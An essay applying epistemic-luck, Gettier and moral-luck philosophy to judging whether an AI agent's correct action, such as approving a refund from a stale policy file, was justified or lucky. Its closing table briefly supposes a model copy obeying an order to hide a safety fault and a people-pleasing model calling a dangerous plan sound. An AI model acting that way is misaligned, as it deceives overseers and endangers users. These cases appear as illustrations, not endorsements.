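# When an AI agent's correct action is justified and when it is lucky

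## What makes a correct action lucky

An AI agent is a system, now usually a large language model with tools, that pursues a task over several steps by reading information, using those tools and changing things. An agent can get a task right by accident, just as a person can. Philosophers call the human version epistemic luck, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* defines broadly as any way a person can have a true belief by accident. Most work on epistemic luck concerns what people know, but much of it also applies to what agents do.

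An online shop uses an AI agent to decide refunds. A customer asks for a refund on an order returned after 26 days. The agent opens a policy file, finds a limit of 30 days for all products, and approves the refund. The file is out of date. The current policy allows 14 days for four of the shop's five equally common product categories and 30 days for the fifth. This order belongs to the fifth category, so the refund is correct. If the item had come from any other category, the agent would have read the same file, reasoned in the same way and paid a refund that the shop did not owe.

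A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, including everything it read, wrote and did along the way. Under outcome scoring, which grades a run only by its final result, this run gets full marks. So does the run of a second agent that looked up the current policy, checked the product's category and approved the refund on that basis. But if the next 26-day return comes from a random category, the first agent has a four in five chance of getting it wrong. Its refund was a lucky success, meaning an action that was correct only by accident, given how the agent arrived at it.

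### The stopped clock and the ten coins

*Real Knowledge Undermining Luck* (van Riel, 2016) quotes the best-known human parallel, which Bertrand Russell gave in 1948. A man looks at a stopped clock that he thinks is going, and he happens to look at the moment when it is right. He forms a true belief about the time, but he does not know the time.

The refund case closely resembles the clock case, but the clock's hands match the hour by pure coincidence, whereas the old 30-day rule matches the current one because the shop left this category unchanged. The refund is just as accidental, though, because nothing the agent read distinguished the category that kept the old limit from the four that lost it.

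Why doesn't the man know the time, given that he is right about it? Plato already saw that being right is not enough. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates points out that a jury can reach a true verdict through a speaker's rhetorical skill or through hearsay, and that such a jury does not know what happened. Before 1963 most philosophers of knowledge held that the missing ingredient was justification. On their account a person S knows a proposition P if and only if

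1. P is true,
2. S believes that P, and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

The third condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. A card player who guesses the top card of a shuffled 32-card deck has a 1 in 32 chance of being right, but even if the guess is correct, we wouldn't say the player knew the card, because the player had no evidence. The man with the clock is harder to exclude because he has evidence of a kind that people rely on every day.

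Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that the account of knowledge as justified true belief fails. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false. He also assumed that valid deduction preserves justification, so if S is justified in believing P, and deduces Q from P, then S is justified in believing Q. His first case runs as follows.

1. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket.
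2. Smith therefore believes, on strong evidence, that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket.
3. From this Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. The deduction is valid, so he is justified in believing this too.
4. In fact Smith himself will get the job. He also has ten coins in his own pocket, and is unaware of it.

Smith's conclusion is true, he believes it, and he is justified in believing it. He still doesn't know it, because the coins in his own pocket make it true, while all his evidence is about the coins in Jones's pocket.

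The refund has the same structure. "Every product has a 30-day limit" is false. It entails "this product has a 30-day limit", which is true, but only because of the current policy, which the agent never saw. The comparison assumes that the agent had good reason to rely on the file. If a line in the file marked it as superseded, the agent's grounds were poor from the start, and its success looks more like the card player's guess than like Smith's conclusion.

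### Bad luck, then good luck

Philosophers spent the next thirty years trying to repair the definition, usually by adding a fourth condition, and critics kept finding new counterexamples. Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, explained why. She argued that in each case bad luck spoils the believer's grounds, and good luck then makes the belief true anyway. Smith was unlucky that the president's assurance was wrong, then lucky that he also had ten coins in his own pocket. For the agent, the bad luck was in its file and the good luck was in the product category.

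Zagzebski gave a general method for constructing such cases. It starts with a belief that is justified strongly enough for knowledge but is false through bad luck, then adds a second accident, unconnected with the justification, that makes the belief true. The belief is now true and as well justified as before, but the believer still doesn't know it. The method works for any condition added to true belief, as long as that condition is closely tied to truth without guaranteeing it. In one of her examples, a doctor diagnoses a virus from symptoms and a blood test that would normally be conclusive. A different, unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and an old infection explains the antibodies. By coincidence, the patient has also caught the diagnosed virus, but too recently for it to have affected either.

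The recipe applies only when the first failure is a matter of luck. If a shop routinely leaves old files where its agents will read them, an agent's bad information is no accident. It comes from an unreliable source, so the agent's grounds are weak, which is a different fault and needs a different repair.

Checking a run for false premises does not reliably show whether its success was lucky. Philosophers tried an equivalent test early on, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey gives counterexamples in both directions. Suppose Smith wrongly believes that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. If Smith is sitting in a Barcelona café with Brown at the time, he knows that the either-or statement is true despite the false premise, because he has a second, sound reason to believe it. Likewise, a refund agent that read the stale file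 and also read the current product page would not be lucky. Now suppose a man strikes a match of a brand that he knows has always lit. This match is the first defective one ever made, but a freak burst of radiation lights it. All his evidence was true, yet his belief that the match would light was only luckily true. Similarly, an agent with no false premises might run a script that has worked on every earlier occasion. This time the script fails, and an unrelated repair job happens to fix the damage a second later.

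Zagzebski saw three possible responses to the Gettier problem. One is to define justification so strictly that no false belief counts as justified, which few philosophers accept. Another is to loosen the tie between justification and truth so far that luck no longer seems objectionable. The third is to add a condition about luck to the definition of knowledge. A minority of philosophers reject the problem. *Combating anti anti-luck epistemology* examines the view of one of them, Stephen Hetherington, who holds that Gettier's cases are not counterexamples and that knowledge can be lucky. If he is right, the refund agent did know that the order qualified, but four refunds in five would still be wrong.

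### Luck that does no harm

Some accidents in a run are harmless. Yamada's *Getting It Right By Accident* quotes Peter Unger's 1968 proposal that a man knows something if and only if it is "not at all accidental" that he is right about it. Only an accident in his being right counts against knowledge, so Unger set aside three kinds of luck as harmless.

An agent can know a fact that is itself an accident. A witness can know that a car crash happened even though it might not have, and an agent can know that an order came back on day 26 even though the customer nearly forgot to post it. The knower's existence may also be an accident. The sole survivor of a plane crash certainly knows that she survived, and the counterpart for an agent is a run that escaped a server failure that ended the others. Finally, the knower's abilities may be an accident. A man can know that somebody shot him even though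 the bullet nearly destroyed his ability to reason, and an agent can read a policy correctly even though its operator nearly installed a version that could not open the file.

The most important distinction here is between evidential luck and veritic luck, which Mylan Engel drew in a 1992 paper. Evidential luck is luck in having the evidence at all. Suppose a robber's mask slips for a moment, and the bank teller looks up and sees that the robber is the president of the bank. The teller was lucky to look up just then, but given what the teller saw, it is no accident that the resulting belief is true, and the teller knows who the robber is. Similarly, an agent has evidential luck when a colleague uploads the current policy a minute before the run begins and the agent finds it. Veritic luck is luck in the belief's being true, given the evidence for it. Smith and the man with the clock have this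 kind of luck, and so does the refund agent with its stale file.

Hamid Vahid argued in 2001 that evidential luck can prevent knowledge, because a person fails to know when the belief could easily have been unjustified. He had in mind a woman who reads a true newspaper report of an assassination and happens to miss the false denial on television that has confused everyone else. But his condition also applies to the teller, who could easily have kept looking down at the cash drawer. The teller plainly knows, so the condition seems too strict.

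A harder difficulty is that luck can be measured against the evidence, as Engel does, or against the method, as Duncan Pritchard does. On Pritchard's 2005 account, a true belief is lucky if it would be false in most nearby possible situations in which the person formed it in the same way. The two measures usually give the same result, but they differ when an agent finds five copies of the policy in a folder, four of them stale, and opens the current one at random. The refund it then issues is not lucky given the evidence, but it is lucky given the method, because choosing a file that way would mostly have led to a wrong rule. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which a driver sees a real barn, without knowing that the surrounding county is full of painted barn fronts that look identical from the road. Most philosophers deny that the driver knows there is a barn.

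Van Riel adds to the example by supposing that a reliable friend had told the driver that either a barn or a church stands at that crossing. His intuition is that the driver now knows, even if the tip played no part in forming the belief, and he concludes that luck is relative to everything that supports a belief, including background information. He acknowledges that the argument rests heavily on that intuition. For someone who has to rely on the agent tomorrow, the method seems the better standard, since the agent will use it again. For someone judging a single refund, the evidence in hand may be all that matters. Before calling a run lucky, it helps to say which of the two standards one is using.

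### Whether an AI system can believe or know anything

All these cases concern people, and the definitions rely on "belief" and "knowledge". There is serious disagreement about whether either word applies to an AI system.

The case for applying terms such as "belief" to AI agents usually begins with Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts this as a working definition. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, similarly uses words such as "grounded" literally, but applies them based on how a system functions, without reference to inner experience. On this functional reading, saying that the refund agent believes the limit is 30 days means predicting that it will approve a return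 on day 29, refuse one on day 31 and quote 30 days to a customer who asks.

Is there anything there to predict? Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might need screening for kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For every case they put 16 different requests to the model, some asking for a probability and some for a decision or a bet. They then supposed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision j the assumed link was

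logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j greater than zero,

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The formula means only that a higher degree of belief makes a "yes" more likely, with a threshold and a steepness that can differ from one request to another. If a model had no stable view of a case, no single number could tie its answers together.

Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number, z, from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Asking the best models for a probability recovered over 90 per cent of this predictive power. In a further experiment, two models each reasoned about the same case several times before being asked for a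 probability. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning preceded them. Beliefs in this sense therefore belong partly to the individual run and not just to the model, which suits the study of agents. These experiments covered only single decisions, so it is still open whether one inferred belief predicts an agent's conduct through fifty steps of tool use.

A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that the models have beliefs, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge about their own results. Some objections are about meaning. John Searle argued that manipulating symbols by rule does not amount to understanding them, and Stevan Harnad argued that symbols without a sensory connection to the world have no meaning for the system. Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which produce plausible text without understanding it. Other objections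 are about stability. Earlier studies found that some models contradicted themselves when a question was reworded, or acted against their stated confidence, although people do this too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adds that a change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

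Philosophical theories of belief divide along similar lines. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a wide range of them imply that language agents have beliefs, including the view that a belief is a sentence stored in an inner language and the view that it is a bundle of dispositions. The clearest exception is psychofunctionalism, which ties belief to the kind of internal organisation psychology finds in humans. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no universally accepted theory of belief exists to settle the matter.

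The definition of knowledge is even more contested. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned five philosophical definitions into tests for language models. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, how much they agreed with each definition.

| Knowledge is | Version for a language model | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
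|---|---|---|---|
| true belief | high confidence in the claim and in all that follows from it, with no contradictions | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| justified true belief | confidence in a true claim, plus a rationale that people can inspect | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| a basic state that nothing simpler explains | the claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
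| true belief from intellectual virtue | only truthfulness causes the belief | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| belief that yields correct predictions | the claim and its relevant consequences probably hold up | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |

The same model can fail one definition and pass another. Llama-3-8B, a small model, answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. Fierro and colleagues conclude that it fails the first definition because it contradicts itself, but passes the second because it could give a sound explanation of why platypuses count as mammals.

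The definitions also give different results for the refund agent. It can produce a rationale that anyone can inspect, and its claim about this order is true, so under the second definition, read literally, it knows that the order qualifies. Gettier's objection therefore applies here too. Only the virtue definition was designed to exclude such cases, and Fierro and colleagues regard testing for it as an open problem.

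When asked whether language models know anything at present, 54 per cent of the philosophers said no and 11 per cent said yes, while 31 per cent of the computer scientists said no and 34 per cent said yes. When asked whether language models could know anything in theory, 24 per cent of the philosophers and 55 per cent of the computer scientists said yes. The respondents were volunteers from mailing lists judging the models of 2024, so the figures are better evidence of disagreement than of current opinion.

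The vocabulary can also mislead when people apply it too quickly. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) describes agent frameworks that fail to clearly separate what a system observed from what it generated, so that a claim is treated as knowledge even though nothing connects its justification to the fact. The paper calls this an architectural form of the Gettier problem. Strictly, a guess that comes back to the agent looking like a record was never justified, so it differs from Smith's belief, which was. Chacón Sartori counts it as epistemic luck when a model speeds up a program but gives the wrong reason for the improvement. That may also be too quick, because he traces such successes to sound rules of thumb absorbed in training, and a sound rule can work even when the model explains it badly.

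Much of what people need to ask about a lucky success can be answered without settling whether machines have beliefs. We can change the product category and run the agent again to see whether its method is safe, meaning roughly that it would also give a correct result in nearly all the situations that could easily have arisen instead. We can also use observation and experiment to find out what information the agent had, which part of it produced the decision, and how well a score on old tasks predicts performance on new ones. The same methods can largely settle whether a success was what Ernest Sosa calls apt, that is, due to the performer's competence. A sceptic about machine belief can accept all these results by reading "belief" as shorthand for information that the system uses as a premise.

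Motive is different because asking whether an agent refunded a customer because the customer was owed the money, or whether it knowingly misled someone, means asking about something that at least works like an aim or a belief. Reading "aim" and "belief" functionally may be enough to answer those questions. It is much less clear that this reading is enough for praise and blame, which Thomas Nagel's kinds of moral luck bear on, because a system might be entirely predictable when treated as a believer and still not be the sort of thing that deserves either.

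## Judging a decision by what the agent had to go on

An action is justified if it was reasonable given what the agent had to go on when it acted, regardless of the outcome. Justified and unjustified actions can each turn out well or badly, so there are four combinations. Suppose an operator asks an agent to free space on a company server, and the agent deletes an old folder.

| | Good result | Bad result |
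|---|---|---|
| **Justified** | The agent confirms that nothing has opened the folder for a year, tests the backup and deletes the folder. Nobody misses it. | The agent makes the same checks. That night a disk fault destroys the backup, and in the morning the company's lawyers ask for the folder. |
| **Unjustified** | The agent deletes the folder because its name contains the word "old". Nobody misses it. | The agent deletes the folder for the same reason. It held the only copy of last year's invoices. |

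Outcome scoring gives the two harmless deletions the same score and penalises a careful agent for a disk fault that occurred after it had done everything right.

If nothing in the refund agent's policy file suggested that the file was out of date, the agent belongs in the top left, because the refund was both reasonable and correct, even though it was also lucky. A lucky success can come from a bad decision that happens to work, like deleting a folder because of its name, or from a reasonable decision that turns out correct by accident. Philosophers and decision theorists mostly agree about the bad decision, but they disagree about whether the refund agent did anything wrong.

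### A cure the doctor should not have prescribed

The usual way to judge a choice under uncertainty is by its expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. The best-known illustration is a case that Frank Jackson published in 1991, which Spelman (2017) discusses at length in *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief*. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which.

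Jackson's case has no numbers, but suppose that the relief is certain and worth 70, that a cure is worth 100, and that death is worth −1000. Then

- expected value of A = 70
- expected value of B = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1000) = −450

and C has the same expected value as B. If Jill prescribes B and John recovers, he is 30 points better off than he would have been with A. No other choice could have given a better result, and the choice was still unjustified. On these numbers Jill would need to be more than 97 per cent sure that B was the cure before it became a better bet than A. A short record of success wouldn't vindicate her either, since a doctor who picks blindly between B and C has a 1 in 32 chance of curing five patients in a row.

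In this story B was best in fact and A was best on the evidence. Some philosophers have held that what a person ought to do depends only on what is best in fact. W. D. Ross once accepted that if he promised to return a book and it arrived, he had done his duty, however carelessly he had posted it. G. E. Moore tried to make this view easier to accept by separating wrongdoing from blame. He thought that a driver who fails to slow down at a crossroads that happens to be empty may be to blame for taking the risk without having done wrong.

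Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, argues that Jackson's case defeats Moore's reply. In Zimmerman's version, a doctor driving to a patient comes to a fork with three routes. Route A takes 30 minutes. Of the other two routes, one takes 25 minutes and the other takes two hours because of roadworks, but the doctor doesn't know which is which. Choosing between those two at random would take 72.5 minutes on average, so the doctor ought to take A. Moore can explain how a careful person might miss the best option by mistake, but this doctor knows that A is not the fastest route, takes it deliberately, and is right to do so.

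Peter Graham, whose defence of the older view Spelman discusses, rejects this conclusion. He replies that the "should" in "Jill should prescribe A" is merely pragmatic and reveals nothing about her moral obligations. Spelman thinks "should" is ambiguous. If a colleague later tells Jill that B was the cure, she can truthfully say "I should have prescribed B", but she would not say that she had violated a moral obligation. *A Consequentialist Distinction between What We Ought to Do* (2008) proposes as a compromise that we ought to do what is in fact best but ought to try to do what is best in expectation.

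A grader can leave this dispute unresolved as long as he or she keeps the two standards separate. If an answer key written with hindsight lists drug B, a grader who uses it to judge decisions will mark down an agent for choosing drug A, even though A was the only sensible choice given what the agent knew.

What the agent "had to go on" could mean either its beliefs or its evidence. Spelman argues that moral obligations depend on a person's beliefs. Zimmerman argues that they depend on the available evidence, and so on what the person would be justified in believing. These standards give different verdicts if the refund agent's file has a line marking it as superseded and the agent skips that line. The agent did what it believed was best, but its evidence was against that action. One of Zimmerman's objections to the belief standard is that it makes careful inquiry pointless, since believing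 an act to be best would already make it right. The evidence standard is also easier to apply when grading agents, because graders can see from the record of a run which files the agent opened but have to infer its beliefs.

### When to look further

Jill might be able to order a test before prescribing anything. If the test showed for certain which drug was the cure, she could get 100 instead of 70, so it would be worth up to 30 points to her. Information has value in this calculation only if it could change the decision, so a test that was right 95 per cent of the time would be worth nothing. Following its advice would have an expected value of 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−1000) = 45, which is less than 70, so she would prescribe A whatever the test showed. At 99 per cent accuracy, the expected value would rise to 89 and the test would be worth 19 points.

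The refund agent can reason the same way. Suppose one in twenty of the shop's policy files is out of date, an out-of-date file gives the wrong answer for four products in five, and a wrong refund costs the shop $50. Approving a 26-day return without checking then has an expected cost of 0.05 × 0.8 × $50 = $2. A conclusive check is worth making if it costs less than $2, as opening one more page usually does. The check is worthless for an order returned on day 10, because the shop owes the refund under both the old and new limits.

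A refund can therefore be reasonable given the agent's evidence, even if the agent was careless to gather so little. Zimmerman makes a similar point about the doctor at the fork. The doctor may have had a duty to find out beforehand where the roadworks were, but for a doctor who has reached the fork without knowing, route A is still the right one. A grader who gives a single mark for the whole run will confuse the decision to stop looking for evidence with the decision to pay the refund.

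Philosophers disagree about which moral theories can account for a duty to look. Smith (2014), in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, argues that theories on which our duties depend on our beliefs cannot correctly determine when someone ought to gather more information. *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information* (2016) defends such theories by working out how much moral weight they should give to particular actions. Lee-Stronach (2020), in *The Problem of Ignorance*, argues that defenders of these theories can use decision theory to weigh the moral importance of information, much as the calculations above do with money and health.

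The duty must have limits, whatever its source. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) notes that a duty to question all of one's beliefs seems poor advice, while a duty to reflect "to some reasonable degree" is too vague to help. An agent that verified every file against every other file would never issue a refund. The expected-cost calculation at least tells the agent when to stop checking, but it requires an estimate of how often files go out of date, and an agent new to the shop may have no good way to make one.

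### Whether the agent has to know

Suppose the refund agent searched as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably ask and still found only the stale file. Its belief that the product had a 30-day limit was justified and true, but it was not knowledge because, as in Gettier's cases, it was true by luck. Does that make the refund a mistake?

Hawthorne and Stanley hold in *Knowledge and Action* that one should treat a proposition p as a reason for acting only if one knows that p. They also think that knowing p is enough when the choice depends on p, meaning that the best option if p is true differs from the best option if p is false. The refund agent's choice on day 26 depends on whether the product has a 30-day limit, since the agent should approve the refund if it does and refuse if the limit is 14 days. On day 10 the choice would not depend on this, since the agent should approve the refund under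 either limit.

Hawthorne and Stanley's most persuasive example is a lottery with 10,000 tickets and one $5,000 prize. Someone offers you a cent for your ticket. You reason that you will lose, that a losing ticket is worth nothing, and that a cent is better than nothing, so you should sell. The premise that you will lose is 99.99 per cent probable, yet the reasoning is absurd, because the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. They argue that you can't use that premise because you don't know that you will lose.

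The rule applies to reasons, so a reason can break it even when the action was right. Suppose someone offers you five dollars for a ticket with an expected return of two dollars. You should sell, but "I will lose" is still a bad reason for selling. An agent might also be right to run a database update that has a 2 per cent risk of failure. But if it acts on the premise that the update will not fail, it has no reason to make a backup first.

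Expected value and the knowledge rule therefore do not directly compete. In a comment on Schwarz's critical 2007 blog post, *Should one act only upon what one knows?*, Stanley says that we use decision theory to work out what to do, while the knowledge rule concerns which propositions are good reasons for doing it. The rule also allows acting under uncertainty. Jill, for example, can act on her knowledge that B has an even chance of killing John. The refund agent knew that a file in the shop's folder gave a limit of 30 days, and it could have used that as its premise. It would then have had to consider how often such files are out of date, which leads back to the two-dollar calculation.

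Schwarz thinks this move saves the rule by making it uninteresting. In his example, Mary is looking for Fred in a park, sees Fred's friend Ted in the distance and heads towards him. If the man is only Ted's double, Mary knows only that Ted seems to be there. Schwarz argues that if defenders of the rule keep falling back on premises like that one, their account relies entirely on evidence, and knowledge adds nothing. On his view, Mary acts rationally because her choice makes sense given how confident she is and what is at stake. Even if her confidence was unreasonable, that is no reason to criticise her decision to walk over.

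### Excuses and justifications

Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, gives a counterexample that closely resembles the refund case. A woman has arranged to meet her partner for lunch at one o'clock. She checks the railway's website, sees an express at 12.20 and leaves her office at noon to catch it. A hacker has replaced all the current timetables with last season's, but both list an express at 12.20. Her belief is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge. Brown finds nothing wrong with relying on it. If her partner later heard about the hacker, he would not complain that, since she hadn't known about the train, she should have left earlier.

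Hawthorne and Stanley answer that in such cases the woman has an excuse. Someone with a justification has met the standard, while someone with an excuse has not met it but is not to blame. A person who has every reason to think that she knows about the train, but doesn't know, has broken the rule excusably. They argue that her need for an excuse is itself a sign that there is a rule to break. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe may also have an excuse, but not if he was aware that he didn't know. By the same standard, an agent whose notes include "I have not confirmed that this policy is current" has no excuse if it pays the refund anyway.

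Brown denies that the woman needs an excuse. She argues that it still seems appropriate for the woman to reason from her belief about the train, even when we judge her reasoning separately from her as a person. Brown supports this with a case in which someone fails to act. A man sees "potatoes" on a shopping list on the kitchen table, goes to the shop for beer and comes home without potatoes. His children wrote the list as a joke, but the family really has run out, so his belief that they are out of potatoes is justified and true but isn't knowledge. It would be ridiculous for him to defend himself by saying that he didn't *know* they were out. If we can fault him for ignoring that belief, it was good enough to act on.

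Brown also doubts the everyday evidence for the rule. People do criticise one another by saying "you didn't know that", but a fact can matter to a criticism without being a general requirement. Someone might defend giving Alison the largest portion of stew by pointing out that she is training for a marathon, but that doesn't mean only marathon runners may have large portions. Brown thinks the standard varies with context. It is often knowledge, but it can be less or more. For example, an operator might reasonably want an agent to double-check something it already knows before destroying the only copy of a file.

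Clayton Littlejohn, in *Must We Act Only on What We Know?*, also rejects the knowledge rule but still requires truth. He holds that a premise relevant to a choice is fit to act on if the agent's belief in it is both justified and true. In his example, Audrey and Cooper are passing through a land full of counterfeit money without realising it. Audrey repays the ten dollars she owes Cooper, and her notes happen to be genuine. She doesn't know that she has repaid him, but it is hard to say what was wrong with acting on the belief that she was doing so, since Cooper has his money and she was not careless.

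Littlejohn uses an example to explain why false beliefs are different. A prison guard has orders to shoot escaping prisoners. He aims at Tobias, an actor who is rehearsing the part of an inmate and looks exactly like an escaping prisoner. A colleague who knows the truth is permitted to stop the guard by force, which suggests that the guard ought not to shoot, however reasonable his mistake. Now suppose that George, a real prisoner, tries to escape among actors dressed as prisoners. The guard reasonably and correctly believes that George is escaping, but he doesn't know it. His orders require him to shoot, but the knowledge rule forbids him to act on the only premise that could support shooting. Littlejohn regards this as a contradiction. Hawthorne and Stanley could reply that their rule is about reasons and leaves open what the guard should do, but he has no better reason for shooting. The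 refund agent is in a similar position, because the shop owed the refund and the stale file was the agent's only ground for paying it.

Other critics require neither knowledge nor truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* cites Mikkel Gerken's argument that the standard is weaker than knowledge, such as justification or warrant. It also lists him among the critics who think that the appeal to excuses multiplies the senses in which an act can be proper, or is too general. The worry about generality is that someone who held that we should act only on certainties could excuse every counterexample in the same way.

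In *The knowledge norm of apt practical reasoning*, Mueller (2021) looks for a different role for knowledge. In one of his cases, Jason goes to the fridge for the milk he bought the night before. A burglar has stolen it, but a roommate who normally buys soy milk happens to have replaced it. Mueller thinks it is rational for Jason to act on his belief that there is milk in the fridge, but that Jason doesn't deserve credit for having reasoned his way to a plan that works. He thinks knowledge matters for that credit.

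For the refund agent, Brown's verdict seems better. Given the search it had made, nothing the agent had seen gave it reason to act differently, and it is hard to see what instruction would have improved its decision. But calling the refund justified can hide a problem that needs fixing. Hawthorne and Stanley point out elsewhere in their paper that someone can act and reason exactly as they should on one occasion and still reveal a disposition that would lead to disaster in similar cases. A grader can record that danger without counting it against the decision.

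A grader's assessment of three versions of the refund would depend on which view the grader followed. In all three, the agent relies on the stale file.

| Standard | No warning in the file, refund correct | No warning in the file, refund wrong | File marked as superseded, refund correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result alone | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| Knowledge | Acted on something it did not know; excused | Acted on something it did not know; excused | Acted on something it did not know; no excuse |
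| Justified true belief | Justified | Not justified, but the mistake was reasonable | Not justified |
| Justified belief | Justified | Justified | Not justified |
| Expected value, given the agent's confidence | Rational | Rational | Rational given its confidence, but the confidence was unreasonable |

In the run where the agent ignored the warning, it was at fault by every standard except the result alone, so a grader can record that fault without deciding whether acting requires knowledge. That question does affect what to write about an agent that had no warning. In that case, a short description such as "reasonable reliance on an out-of-date file" is more useful than "justified" or "excused".

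### How results distort judgments of decisions

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) reported five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions and monetary gambles that other people had made under uncertainty, and how each had turned out. The students rated the quality of the thinking, the competence of the decision maker, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. Their ratings were higher when the outcome was good than when it was bad.

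The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker. Otherwise, the effect might not have been a bias, because a result can be evidence about a decision that nobody observed. Suppose half of a company's agents are careful and succeed 95 per cent of the time, while the other half are careless and succeed 50 per cent of the time. One success raises the probability that an agent is careful from 50 to about 66 per cent, so someone who sees only the result is right to take account of it. A grader with the full record of a run is more like the students, who could already see what the decision was based on.

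The first of the original experiments had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it online with 692 in a preregistered study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, and found that the outcome of a decision affected how people rated its quality. In the original, the same participants judged both successes and failures, so they could notice that they were treating similar decisions differently. Aiyer and colleagues changed the design so that no participant judged both. They also examined how the outcome affected views of the decision maker's responsibility, and whether participants thought that others would have chosen the same way.

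Lewis and Simmons (2019), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, describe outcome bias as pervasive and note that it also appears in judgments about ethics. In their experiments on choices people had yet to make, people were keener to improve their chances of success when success was already likely, the opposite of what Lewis and Simmons had expected. Raising the chance from 90 to 95 per cent mattered more to people than raising it from 10 to 15, although both add the same expected value. Lewis and Simmons suggest that outcome bias affects these choices before the outcome is known. If the same holds for people who build agents, they may put too little effort into checks for tasks that will probably fail anyway.

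The decision makers in Baron and Hershey's studies were people, so extending the result to AI agents assumes that graders who know how a run ended will judge a machine's reasoning in much the same way. A grader can easily guard against this possibility by reading the run up to the moment of action, writing down whether the action was reasonable, and only then finding out what happened.

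## Moral luck and doing the right thing for the right reason

A bad result does not show that a decision was unreasonable, and many people think it should not affect blame either. If a woman treads on your foot because somebody pushed her, you stop blaming her once you learn about the push. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the idea behind this reaction the control principle, under which we may judge people morally only for what depends on factors they control. It follows that two people deserve the same judgment if they differ only in ways neither of them controlled.

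In practice, people often judge a person for something that depends largely on factors beyond his control. Thomas Nagel called such cases moral luck. Suppose two men drive home drunk along the same road. One arrives safely, and the other kills a child who runs out in front of him. Most of us blame the second man far more, although he drove no worse and had no control over where the child was playing.

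### Gauguin and the lorry driver

Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase "moral luck" in 1976, expected it to sound like a contradiction in terms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes his main example, based loosely on the painter Paul Gauguin. Williams's Gauguin abandons his family and moves to a South Sea island in the hope of becoming a great painter. Nobody could have known in advance whether he would succeed, so Williams held that only success could show that the choice was rational. The luck that determines whether he was right to go has to come from within the project. If island life distracts Gauguin and his painting gets worse, he was wrong to go, but if a freak accident stops him from ever painting again, whether he was right to go remains an open question.

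Williams used the story to argue against the idea that morality is both immune to luck and more important than anything else. Gauguin wronged his family, but people who love his paintings may be glad he went. Williams concluded that either luck can help justify someone morally, or something other than morality sometimes matters more.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this unconvincing, because we can judge the choice by what Gauguin knew about his talent, his family and the island when he left. If he had never painted and merely felt he had greatness in him, he would have chosen badly even if he later succeeded.

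Williams also described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which no bystander can share, and we would think less of him if he felt none. Williams thought this feeling would make no sense if rationality depended only on the driver's situation at the time. But drivers can rarely be certain they did everything possible. He could have driven more slowly or had his brakes checked more recently, so he can reasonably keep wondering whether he did.

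### Nagel's four kinds of luck

Nagel's argument is harder to answer because he found luck in much more than the results of actions. Each of his four kinds of luck has a counterpart for an AI agent.

| Luck in | Human case | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Two people shoot to kill. One of the intended victims trips as the bullet arrives, and survives. | Two runs send a customer list to a wrong address. One address no longer exists, so the slip is harmless. The other belongs to a stranger. |
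| Circumstances | A German collaborates with the Nazis. If his employer had moved him to Argentina in 1929, he might have led a blameless life. | One copy of a model books holidays. Another copy receives an order to hide a safety fault, and obeys. The first would have obeyed too. |
| Character | Genes and upbringing have made a man a coward, and he runs away instead of saving his child. | Training rewarded a model for pleasing people, so it tells a user that a dangerous plan is sound. |
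| Causes | Earlier events that a person did not control lead to everything he does, including his decisions. | Once training is over, an agent's actions follow from its inputs: its instructions, the files it reads and the random numbers that help to choose each word. |

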